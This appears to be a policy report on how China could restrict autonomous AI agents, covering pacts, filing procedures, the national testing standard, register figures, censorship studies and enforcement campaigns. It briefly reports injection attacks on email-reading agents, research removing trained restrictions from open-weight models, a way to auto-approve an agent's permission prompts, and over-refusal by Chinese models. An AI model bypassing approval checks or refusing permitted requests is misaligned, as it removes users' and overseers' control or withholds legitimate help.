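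The second pact is broader. Twenty organisations, led by a research academy under the industry ministry, launched it at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. They cover trust, security, internal governance and user protection, but also shared infrastructure for connecting agents, compatibility between them and faster deployment in manufacturing and commerce. The founders, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, agreed to let industry associations and the public oversee their work on agents.

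Neither pact, as these outlets report them, limits how much an agent may do alone. The pacts could still help anyone who wanted to prohibit autonomous agents, because of who signed them. Tencent and Alibaba supply models and run major apps, while Huawei and Xiaomi make phones and operate app stores. If the ministry wanted to require approval for every payment, its own academy could write that into a revised pact. Most users would notice the change without any new law, though firms outside the pact could carry on as before.

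The Agent Opinions would put some pressure on companies to keep such promises. They propose a voluntary credit evaluation for companies in the agent business, with "lawful disciplinary actions" for abuse of technology, false advertising or hiding defects. A company with a poor rating might lose customers or government contracts, but the rating wouldn't make its agent illegal.

### Ethics review before release

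The policies described so far apply to products on the market or on their way to it, but ethics review could apply to a system still in the laboratory. Zhao presents the 2026 ethics measures as a baseline for AI development, which suggests that they cover research as well as finished services. This is weak evidence that a reviewer could stop work on a highly autonomous agent.

Since December 2023, China's general measures on research ethics have required a committee to approve sensitive research before it starts. Outside experts must also examine projects on a short list, which includes the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

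A research team building an agent to control surgical equipment would clearly fall under that entry. A team building a general office agent could argue that it doesn't, at least until someone connects the agent to something dangerous. It is unclear whether the 2026 measures widen the category to include general-purpose agents.

Even if the category were wide, projects would still be reviewed individually. The first committee to review a project usually belongs to the university or company that wants to do the work, so it has obvious reasons to approve it. To turn ethics review into a ban, the authorities would have to instruct committees and outside experts to refuse highly autonomous systems as a class. Such a ban would at least cover the research that the 2023 Measures exempt.

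### Does the regime reach agents "not at all"?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026), a book-length preprint from October, concludes that China's rules reach "agents not at all". It divides an AI system into eight layers, including source data, model, output, agent and action, and scores six regimes on how far they reach into each layer. Zero means that no provision applies, one means indirect coverage or voluntary guidance, two means a general duty, and three means a specific, enforceable duty.

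China gets full marks for source data, models and outputs. It gets one point for actions, because providers are liable for their services, and zero for agents. Four of the six regimes in the book get zero for agents, so China's score is not unusual. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the scores as their own reading of the law and invite readers to change them.

The book's score for China needs changing. It considers no Chinese texts later than September 2025, so it leaves out the Agent Opinions and the identity standard, both of which were public months before the book came out. On the book's scale, voluntary guidance is worth one point. The phone notice, which came out after the book, would justify two or three points for preinstalled agents because it sets specific duties that the ministry can enforce through a licence. The book gives China an average of 1.0 across the four layers most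 relevant to agents. One point for the agent layer would raise that to 1.25, and three would raise it to 1.75.

"Not at all" was therefore out of date as a description of the whole regime when it appeared, though it is still mostly accurate for an agent on a company's own servers or a programmer's home computer. Darapaneni and colleagues' narrower criticism, that no regime they examined requires authorisation for each action, still holds. The closest equivalent is the signature that the phone notice requests from app developers, but a developer gives it for the whole app, and the user is not involved.

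They were also right about the direction. They noted that China had legislated for each generation of AI as it arrived, and they expected it to do the same for agents.

### Making autonomous decisions illegal

Suppose the leadership decided that agents may no longer take decisions of their own. It would find some of the parts in place:

| Part of a ban | What exists | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | One sentence in the Agent Opinions, repeated in the phone notice | In use, with no threshold for autonomy |
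| Limits on an agent's decisions | Three classes of decision | Policy only, with no decisions assigned |
| Approval before sale | Network access licence for phones and similar devices | Binding |
| Controls in sensitive sectors | Filing, testing and recall | Planned, unless existing law already provides them |
| Identification | Agent identity codes | Part of device licensing, otherwise apparently voluntary |
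| Central register | Registration platforms | Planned |
| Company commitments | Pacts of July and November | Voluntary |
| Review of research | Ethics committees and outside experts | Binding for some projects |
| Penalty for excessive autonomy | None | Missing |
| Limits on private use | None | Missing |

The agencies would first have to specify which decisions fall into each of the three classes, and they could do so more or less strictly. The mildest version would reserve a few acts to the user, such as paying, deleting files and signing contracts. An inspector could test this in an afternoon by giving the agent a shopping list and checking whether it stops before paying. The agent could still plan, search and write code indefinitely, so this version would restrict autonomous agents without banning them.

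A stricter version would abolish the class of decisions left to the agent and require authorisation for everything. A company could comply and still offer an autonomous agent by having users tick one box when they install the app. To prevent this, the rule would have to invalidate blanket authorisations and require fresh approval at each step. It would also have to define a step, since an agent planning a holiday may call its tools dozens of times but spend money only twice. Few people would use an agent that asked permission for every search.

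Even requiring approval at each consequential step wouldn't cover every system at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because a model can write and run new code without spending money or sending a message. The drafters would need a separate rule about code, with an exception for the programming assistants that the Opinions promote.

Regulators would have to put whichever version they chose into a binding text, because the Opinions can't forbid anything. A CAC rule would need grounds in a law or a State Council measure. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation, so a suitable law might be coming. If it had a single article allowing agencies to restrict autonomous decisions, they could write the details themselves.

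Next, the authorities would add the rule to their existing product approvals. This would be easiest for phones, because the ministry already tests how agents behave on a device and could probably add a test for user approval without a new law. It also reviews upgrades, so a manufacturer couldn't get a limited agent licensed and then release a more autonomous version without review. For cloud services, the officials who now test a model's answers would have to start testing its actions, which takes longer and requires realistic accounts, websites and payment systems.

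To find agents that skipped approval, the authorities would have to make identity codes compulsory and order platforms to refuse agents without them. The standard provides the technical format for the codes, but the authorities would still need a body with the power to issue and cancel them and a way to detect agents posing as human users. They would also have to create the missing penalty.

To ban internal use of agents, the authorities would have to repeal or override the exemption in the 2023 Measures. An agent that a furniture manufacturer uses internally doesn't go through an app store or need a phone licence, so enforcement would depend on inspections or reports from the model's supplier. Private users would be even harder to reach. None of the 2026 agent policies imposes duties on people who run agents for themselves, and the Opinions encourage Chinese open-source communities to build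 the frameworks these people would use.

Finally, the agencies would have to withdraw much of their own policy. The Agent Opinions recommend 19 areas of use, from dispatching electricity to drafting court documents, and support a national plan that Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) links to 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027. Nearly all of that could continue under a rule confined to payments and deletions, but not under a ban on autonomous decisions, because the Opinions treat the ability to decide autonomously as part of what makes a system an agent.

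## How filing works, according to lawyers who do it

A ban carried out through the filing system would depend on how officials handle applications, which the published rules describe only in small part. Most of what outsiders know comes from the lawyers and consultants who prepare the applications, along with a few official guides and a national standard.

### Algorithm filing

The law firm Zhong Lun, drawing on its own cases, describes three steps for filing an algorithm online. The company first enters details about itself, which an official approves by hand. It then describes the algorithm, and finally the product that uses it. It also uploads a table of its internal policies and the department responsible for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a short text for publication. The self-assessment report covers the algorithm's workflow, data, model and intervention strategies,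 then the risks and the measures against them. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide on the website of Guangzhou's industry bureau, also lists a letter of commitment among the documents.

The self-assessment template depends on the type of algorithm. Pi and colleagues list seven types, including recommendation, ranking, scheduling and two kinds of generative AI. There is no template for agents. An agent's maker would presumably use a generative AI template, which focuses on national security, misinformation and harmful output.

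Bit Wise found this filing largely a formality, but it can still be slow. Zhong Lun has seen cases take more than two months, instead of the official thirty working days, because officials sent papers back for revision. Some companies also file the same model twice. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its own app and website and again as technology for business customers.

### Large-model filing

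Companies with a public chatbot or image generator then go through the large-model filing. *AI企业出海（二）* (2026), the law firm Han Kun's guide for AI companies seeking investment, includes services that write code for the public among those covered by the filing, so the maker of a public coding agent should expect to file.

The Guangzhou guide sets out the sequence. The company contacts the provincial internet office, obtains a form, assesses its own model and submits the results. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it isn't satisfied, the company revises the documents or the model in line with the office's comments and resubmits. Once the province approves, the national CAC reviews the documents and the technology again, then either issues a number or makes the company start over.

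Han Kun's lawyers describe the same two levels, based on their own projects. By these accounts, provincial offices both test models and forward the paperwork to Beijing. Bit Wise's sources had disagreed about this.

The company hands over a good deal more than for an algorithm filing:

- a security assessment report, with the results of its own tests
- the service agreement and privacy policy that users will see
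- its data annotation rules, the instructions for the people who label training examples
- the list of keywords it blocks
- the questions it used to test the model
- test accounts for the officials, some with the service's moderation layer switched on and some with it off

Chatbots often have separate software that screens questions and deletes answers. The accounts without this software let officials see how the model behaves on its own.

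A company may go through several rounds with officials, retraining its model each time until they are satisfied. In July 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou described the process to the *Financial Times*, in an interview that Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length. A special CAC team came to the company's office and ran the audit from a conference room. The company failed the first time and wasn't clear why, so its staff asked other companies. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The company passed on its second attempt, after months.

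One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that a company can't really fail the filing process. A company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time. If officials disliked a company's agent, the company might therefore never receive either a filing number or a refusal that it could show to a court or a newspaper.

### The standard behind the tests

The company's own tests follow a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates it in full. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues call it a de facto benchmark for large-model filing. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it.

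The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets minimum numbers of blocked keywords and test questions for them:

| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | None set | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | None set | 20 |
| Inaccuracy or unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | None set | 20 |

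The first group includes subversion and separatism, but also terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the company updates it weekly. The question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, with monthly updates, and at least 850 of the questions must concern the first two groups. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that the standard prioritizes the regime's political security, and the minimums fit that reading.

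To test a model, the company has people check its answers to at least 1,000 questions from the question bank and has software check its answers to at least 1,000. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test which questions the model refuses. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample from the first bank, which covers politics and discrimination. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample from the second, which contains acceptable questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The second bank prevents a company from passing by having its chatbot refuse every question that mentions China.

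A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96 percent of the items that people check by hand must be acceptable.

Companies run all these tests themselves. They could hire an outside agency, but almost none did, Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the 2024 draft. The tests are plain questions and answers, and nobody has to try to trick the model. An anonymous tech worker in Beijing argued that companies could also conceal non-compliant training data from regulators.

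The officials' own tests are separate and probably harder to pass. According to NetEase, which sells compliance services, provincial offices often demand better results than the standard does. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. NetEase profits when companies worry about filing, but the Hangzhou employee's story also suggests that meeting the published numbers isn't always enough.

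### Registration or licence?

Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan agree about more than their opposing conclusions suggest.

Sheehan notes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that Chinese authorities keep records, through filings, of construction projects, published books and even the colour of each car, and that the algorithm registry began as the same kind of record-keeping. After companies launched generative AI products in 2023, regulators began to withhold acceptance of filings until they were satisfied that the model was safe. At first, officials and companies worked out informally what was safe enough. In October 2023, a standards body published a draft with specific tests and pass rates.

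Zhang also describes the process in its early months as licensing. By 31 August 2023, two weeks after the Measures took effect, eleven companies had permission to launch. But she thinks officials relaxed soon afterwards, citing interviews in Hong Kong in December 2023 with lawyers and legal scholars, who said that many companies by then only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. This fits her broader argument that Beijing put growth first and was strict mainly about content that might challenge the party's control of public debate.

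Sheehan and Zhang therefore disagree mostly about what happened after late 2023. On public chatbots and image generators, Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account. The interviews took place between April and June 2024, months after the relaxation Zhang reports, and the lawyers still described officials testing models before launch and holding them back. Zhang's account better fits companies whose dealings with the regulator ended with the algorithm filing. Her interviewees may also have seen an early form of the lighter registration for products built on filed models, although companies can now register without a security assessment report.

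A few interviews can't show how often officials hold a model back, or for how long, and neither can the CAC's published records, which list only successful filings. Bit Wise interviewed "several" unnamed lawyers and warns that companies' experiences could differ and that the procedure could change within three months. Lawyers who guide companies through filing mostly meet companies that want approval and can pay for advice. They are less likely to hear from a developer who launched without filing or dropped a product because approval looked hopeless. They see officials' comments but not the instructions behind them. Law firms also have some commercial reason to make the process sound difficult.

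However, the Guangzhou guide, Han Kun's lawyers and the Hangzhou employee all describe officials testing a model before approving it. For these products, Sheehan is right about how the system works in practice, even though the CAC had no power to create a licence in its own rules.

Han Kun advises companies to have both filings in order before they raise money, because investors' lawyers check them and a gap can delay a deal. A start-up still waiting for a filing number could lose funding as well as miss its launch date.

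### What has changed since 2024

The main change is the growing use of registration, a lighter process for products built on a model that has already been filed. According to the Guangzhou guide, the company submits much the same papers as for a filing, but no security assessment report, and receives an "online number" instead of a filing number. Companies completed 46 registrations and 48 filings in the first two months of 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

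It is less clear how closely officials examine these products. Pi and colleagues describe registration as record-keeping without prior approval of substance. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that local regulators handle registrations, while filings go through a national procedure. But the Guangzhou guide lists the same steps for both, including test accounts, a technical test by the province and a review in Beijing. An app maker in Guangdong might face more scrutiny than one elsewhere, or the guide may omit the lighter procedure for registrations.

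Registration probably reduced the workload of an overloaded regulator. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering thorough checks only for high-risk models. That August, CAC director Zhuang Rongwen promised to improve the filing process for large models and lower its cost to companies.

Local governments now advertise how quickly they process filings. At a press conference in February 2026, Beijing officials said filing took two months on average and credited one-on-one guidance for companies, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). An office that advertises fast approvals is unlikely to start blocking agents without an order from higher authorities.

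The CAC has also accepted filings for AI that runs on phones. Seven such services completed the procedure in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. For models that run on the user's own device, the standard requires the provider to activate the service through an official channel, check output against a keyword list on the device and keep safety logs that the device can upload or export. Similar logs of an agent's actions would help anyone enforcing limits on autonomy. But these duties apply to the provider, not to a person who installs an open-weight model.

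### What officials could learn about an agent

The start-up with the travel-booking agent would have to show that its agent gives acceptable answers. Testers would find out whether it repeats separatist slogans or insults people from Henan, but they could miss that it buys a ticket without asking. An agent could answer every test question perfectly and still spend its user's savings, because the pass rate measures only the content of its answers.

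Two requirements in the standard are more relevant to agents. Providers must monitor for injection attacks, in which somebody feeds the model hostile instructions. This is a serious danger for an agent that reads email, since any sender can put instructions in a message. A service used for "automatic control" must also have protections that suit the risk. An official could read that as a demand for human approval of important actions, though the standard doesn't mention approval. For both requirements, the standard suggests checking the company's documents and logs, and doesn't require anyone to attack the agent or watch it work.

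The standard's forerunner, a technical document from February 2024, told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Bit Wise notes that the document's main text gave no further detail and that the draft national standard of May 2024 dropped the reference. The final standard's list of 31 risks includes nothing similar, so an official who wanted to hold back an agent for being too autonomous would find no category for that in the standard. The drafters may have thought such dangers remote, or they may have had no test for them.

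The test accounts are more promising. If the company connected one to a dummy mailbox and a payment card with a small balance, an official could ask the agent to book a trip and see whether it stopped before paying. The two refusal banks could serve as a model for these tests. One set of tasks would cover actions the agent must not complete alone, such as payments and deletions. The other would cover harmless steps it must complete without asking, so that companies couldn't pass with an agent that asks about everything. The pass rates would need rethinking, because few people would trust an agent with a bank card if it asked before only 90 percent of its payments.

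Officials probably could not judge such systems well. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* account of an earlier meeting at which CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors. He thinks the regulators have improved since then. Some of Bit Wise's lawyers said the CAC had handed its model tests to outside agencies, which could supply the missing expertise, but nobody named the agencies. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify even the documents they already collect.

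Enforcing a ban would take less testing than certifying safety. Testers would have to try an agent many times in varied situations to certify that it always asks before paying, but they could reject it after seeing it act alone once. They could then send the application back for adjustment as often as they liked.

This would work best for companies that file their own models, because the national office makes the final decision on those applications. But many agents are built on another company's model, and much of their autonomy comes from the software around it, which gives the model tools and lets it continue without asking for permission. These products qualify for registration, so their makers don't have to submit a security assessment report on that software. The CAC could close this gap by requiring all agents to go through the large-model filing, including those built on another company's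 model. It developed that procedure in practice before it was written into law, and could probably extend it to agents in the same way.

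## What the register's figures and tests of Chinese models show

The CAC publishes the names of services that complete the filing procedures, and researchers have compiled these lists to study China's AI industry. Thousands of companies file, but the lists don't identify autonomous agents and can't show how many companies never file. Tests of the models are better evidence of the regulator's influence, at least over how models answer political questions.

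### Who files

Pi and colleagues read the official documents and templates behind the register and counted the public entries. The CAC releases the entries in batches of Word documents without a search function, so anyone who wants totals must compile them by hand. As of November 2025, the register had 5,822 public entries from 3,787 companies and other bodies, 76 percent of which had a single entry. Generative AI services for users made up 67.3 percent of the entries, and generative technology supplied to other businesses made up another 20 percent.

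The number of entries a company has is a poor guide to how capable its models are. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance (23), Baidu (19), SenseTime (16) and the chatbot company Xiaobing (14). DeepSeek had two, the first of which appeared seven months before the company released the model that made it famous in January 2025.

The register also isn't a perfect guide to who controls the algorithms. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, from April 2025, counts subsidiaries' filings under their parent company and puts Alibaba first with 66, ahead of Tencent with 52. Alibaba isn't in Pi and colleagues' top five, presumably because its logistics, shopping and food delivery businesses file under their own names.

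Trivium found 3,739 generative tools from roughly 2,000 companies in the register. Nearly 80 percent of the filings came from Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu, so five local internet offices could handle most of the enforcement of a ban on filed products. Bodies with ties to the state held about 22 percent of the entries. A ban would be easier to enforce on those because the authorities could give orders as an owner as well as a regulator. Trivium warns that its figures are preliminary and that it checked only samples of its data on state ties.

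Some companies may file to collect subsidies. Shenzhen's subsidy for each algorithm can reach ten times the maximum fine for failing to file. The size of the register is therefore not a reliable measure of how much companies fear the CAC.

### The CAC's own totals

Most of the 5,822 entries must be algorithm filings, because the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC's) separate list of generative AI services was much shorter at the time. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives 611 filed services and 306 registered applications as of November 2025. The list had more than doubled by 31 October 2026, when companies had completed 1,245 large-model filings and 955 registrations, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

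Earlier totals appear in news reports, including Cui (2025) in China Daily and Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025):

| Date | Large-model filings | Registrations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not given | Cui |
| August 2024 | 188 | Not given | Cui |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 | Cui; MLex, by subtraction |
| March 2025 | 346 | Not given | Xinhua |
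| July 2025 | Over 490 | Not given | Cui |
| November 2025 | 611 | 306 | CEIAS |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

These are cumulative totals, so some of the services may have closed.

Registrations are growing faster than filings. The two were about equal at the start of 2026, but in September and October companies completed 224 registrations and 133 filings. Most new products on the list therefore come through registration, the lighter procedure, and a ban that relied on the large-model filing alone would miss a growing part of the market.

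Beijing had 325 filed services by 28 October 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). That is about a quarter of the national total.

The CAC's notice separately counts three services that run on phones and one humanlike companion among the new filings, but it has no count for agents. Some of the 2,200 services and applications on the list are surely agents in one sense or the other, though the totals don't show how many.

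### What share of services is filed?

According to a May 2024 estimate of unclear origin, companies had filed about 45 percent of 305 Chinese large models. The other 55 percent were not necessarily illegal. A count of models includes those that a university built for research or a company uses only internally, and the 2023 Measures exempt both. It also includes models whose developers were still waiting for approval and had not yet released them to the public. In addition, the CAC lists services, which don't match models one to one. Baidu, for example, filed one model twice.

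Newer figures have the same problem. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reports that Chinese developers had released 1,509 models by July 2025. Cui's figure for the same month was just over 490 filings, which would put the share filed at about a third. Compliance probably didn't fall from 45 percent to a third in fourteen months while the number of filings more than tripled. Developers may have released more models that never became public services in China, or the two totals may count new versions of a model differently.

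Comparing the register with counts of AI companies doesn't help much in judging how complete it is. ECNS's *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (2026) cites an official report that China had more than 6,000 AI companies that year, compared with the 3,787 filers in Pi and colleagues' data. But many AI companies have no public service to file, and the register includes state media outlets and government agencies, which aren't AI companies. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 newly established generative AI companies in six months. The register looks tiny by comparison, but a newly established company may have no product.

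Some evidence suggests that many products exist outside the register. The July bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree reports that regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, over six times the number on the CAC's list of generative services. The 14,000 may include filed products, because a product can have a filing number and still break the rules on content.

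A researcher could make a better estimate by sampling a few hundred AI apps from China's main app stores. The CAC requires a live product to show the name of its model and the filing or registration number in a prominent place or on its details page, so the researcher could look for the numbers and check them against the lists. Nobody seems to have published such a survey, and it would still miss agents that companies use internally or that programmers run at home.

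### What the form records

The form for an algorithm filing is mostly about the company, its data and its product. Pi and colleagues list the fields in detail, and none of them asks how much a system does without human approval. A ban on autonomous agents would need several additions:

| Subject | What the company submits | What a ban would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Business licence, identity of the legal representative, identity and proof of employment of the person responsible for the algorithm | Who can stop the agent while it is running |
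| Product | Functions, access paths, platform, monthly active users | Which tools, accounts and payment methods the agent can use |
| Algorithm | Category, purpose, logic, model architecture, data sources | Whether the agent can write and run new code or start copies of itself |
| Safeguards | Risk measures, controls over personalisation, protection of minors | Which actions need the user's approval |
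| Changes | Updates within ten working days | New tools or permissions before users receive them |

"Access paths" are the routes by which users reach the algorithm, such as a button in an app. A ban would need a list of what the algorithm can reach, but the form doesn't require companies to list its tools. Companies also describe the functions along each path, so officials could learn that a start-up's agent can pay for train tickets if the start-up mentions it there.

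The templates for the security self-assessment have a similar gap. Only the template for scheduling algorithms, such as those that dispatch delivery riders, requires companies to evaluate the algorithm's decisions. The two generative AI templates instead require sections on model security and data security. The maker of an agent built on a language model would therefore have no duty to evaluate the agent's decisions.

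Some existing fields would still help enforce a ban. The authorities could question the responsible person named in the filing, and they could use monthly user numbers to start with the most popular agents. Sheehan and Du found that the form also includes a question about whether an algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. The provider of an agent with access to someone's mailbox would have to answer yes, but so would the providers of many ordinary apps.

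The CAC could probably add the missing fields for tools and approvals quickly. Pi and colleagues note that in 2025 it worked new rules on labelling AI-generated content into the existing procedures, and adding these fields would be no harder. Keeping the answers accurate would be difficult, though, because a developer can connect an agent to a new tool in an afternoon. Developers have ten working days to report a change, so an agent could be quite different from its description for two weeks without anyone breaking the rules.

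Each public entry gives only the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the main purpose and the filing number. Trivium had to use DeepSeek's model to sort the entries by industry, and the resulting categories included pets and real estate but not agents. Someone could search the entries for *zhinengti* ("agent"), but would then have to separate the autonomous agents from the chatbot characters by hand.

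### Testing models with political questions

If the filing system has changed how models behave, the change is most likely to show in political censorship, because most of the tests the CAC requires concern content. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. They based the questions on events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and individually blocked pages of the Chinese Wikipedia. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

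When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The foreign models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, some of them plainly false. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

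Differences in training data can't easily explain the whole gap. If they did, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like the foreign ones when questioned in English. They refused somewhat less in English, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Weak technology is also an unlikely explanation, because the Chinese models came much closer to the foreign ones on 30 less sensitive questions.

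Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the Chinese models, was based on a version from before the 2023 Measures took effect, which suggests that regulation may have contributed. But ChatGLM was also developed at a university, which could explain the difference, and one model is too little evidence to establish the cause. The models date from 2023 and early 2025, so the percentages describe products that developers have since replaced.

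Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a cleverer design. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. In each set of three, the wording was the same except for the names of the cities and the government, which placed the request in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. These are the refusal rates in English:

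| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused far more often when the request concerned China, whereas a generally cautious model would refuse all three versions about equally often. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but steered the user towards official channels for Chinese cities.

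Comparing versions of the same request is also more reliable than comparing countries directly, because each model is measured against itself. When Liu and colleagues compared Chinese and American models on harmful requests, the Chinese models seemed more reluctant about politics in particular. But the comparison covered only eight models, so the difference could easily have been chance, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

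The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people. They refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise support for the government, compared with 23.6 percent of requests to express it. This pattern closely matches the filing rules' focus on "social mobilization capacity". Researchers have found the same pattern on Chinese social media, where censors remove posts that could lead to collective action more readily than they remove criticism.

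These results suggest that Chinese regulation can shape models in considerable detail. But the American models also refused more often when asked about China, and no Chinese regulator tests them before launch. Training data, companies' own caution and state demands could all contribute, and Liu and colleagues can't separate their effects.

Refusal rates can also understate control. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank by 42 percentage points. But 23 percent of political answers avoided the request without refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, instead checked answers for official positions and found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in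 English.

The CAC's testing standard gives companies a reason to train their models to answer with the official line. A model can fail by refusing too many questions or by saying something forbidden, and answering with the official line can avoid both.

The most useful finding for a ban on autonomous agents may be that the models refused far more than they needed to. They refused 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests, three of the four correctly labelled about 95 percent of them as involving no mobilisation. The models may refuse so often because a forbidden answer harms a company more than an unnecessary refusal does. Companies facing a vague rule against autonomy might be equally cautious and make their agents ask for permission more often than the rule required.

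Few people choose a chatbot for its views on petitions, so a company loses little when its chatbot refuses to discuss them. It would lose more by limiting an agent's autonomy, which is a large part of what customers pay for. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to keep as much autonomy as officials allow.

### Does the control survive a download?

A company can restrict a model through training, which changes the model's parameters, or through filters on its own servers. Only restrictions from training remain when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

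Some of the censorship clearly happens on the servers. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put questions about company reports to a range of models. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of them as "high risk" through Moonshot's own interface but answered all 20 through an outside intermediary. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

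Training accounts for another part. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined nine open-weight models and found that slanted answers were far more common than refusals. The newest version of Alibaba's Qwen it tested never refused, but its answers were the most slanted. Liu and colleagues' figures for open-weight models are less informative here because they combine an older Qwen model with Meta's Llama.

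Censorship in one model sometimes carries over to models distilled from it, meaning models trained on its outputs. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research by Naseh and colleagues, who found that this happened with DeepSeek's R1. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a model distilled from it that said there was.

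People with the right skills can also remove the restrictions deliberately. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, independent groups have altered R1 without retraining it from scratch. One method finds and removes the parameters most closely linked to censorship. Its developers report that the resulting model answers sensitive questions and performs almost as well as before on standard tests.

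A Chinese developer could similarly train an open-weight model to stop and request permission before spending money, and the programmer who runs her own agent would get that behavior with the download. It would protect her from some accidents. But if she found the requests annoying, she could add a few lines to the surrounding program to answer "yes" every time, without changing the model's parameters.

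## Penalties and takedowns against companies

The CAC's enforcement notices concern some companies that hadn't registered with it, and many more that broke rules on labels, content or personal data. Regulators have summoned and warned AI companies and had thousands of products taken down, but they have seldom announced a fine.

### Campaigns against AI misuse

The largest figures come from campaigns, in which the CAC announces targets for a few months and then publishes totals. In April 2025 it began a campaign against face-swapping, voice cloning and unlabelled AI content. By 20 June the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). These included mini-programs, apps and agents, as MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) also reports.

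Shanghai published its own results. TechNode reports that the city's internet office looked for six types of violation, including tools that undress people in photos and unregistered AI services. Platforms took down about 2,700 agents.

A second campaign started in April 2026, more than two and a half years after the 2023 Measures took effect, and was to run for four months. This time the CAC checked whether companies had registered their large models, as Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) noted at the launch. The CAC's report on the first phase, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), lists failure to file or register a model first among the campaign's targets. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports further results from 2 September.

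| Campaign | AI products dealt with | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, April to June 2025 | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | About 3,700 | CGTN; MLex |
| Shanghai, from late April 2025 | About 2,700 agents | Over 820,000 | Over 1,400 | TechNode |
| National, first phase of 2026 | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | CAC |
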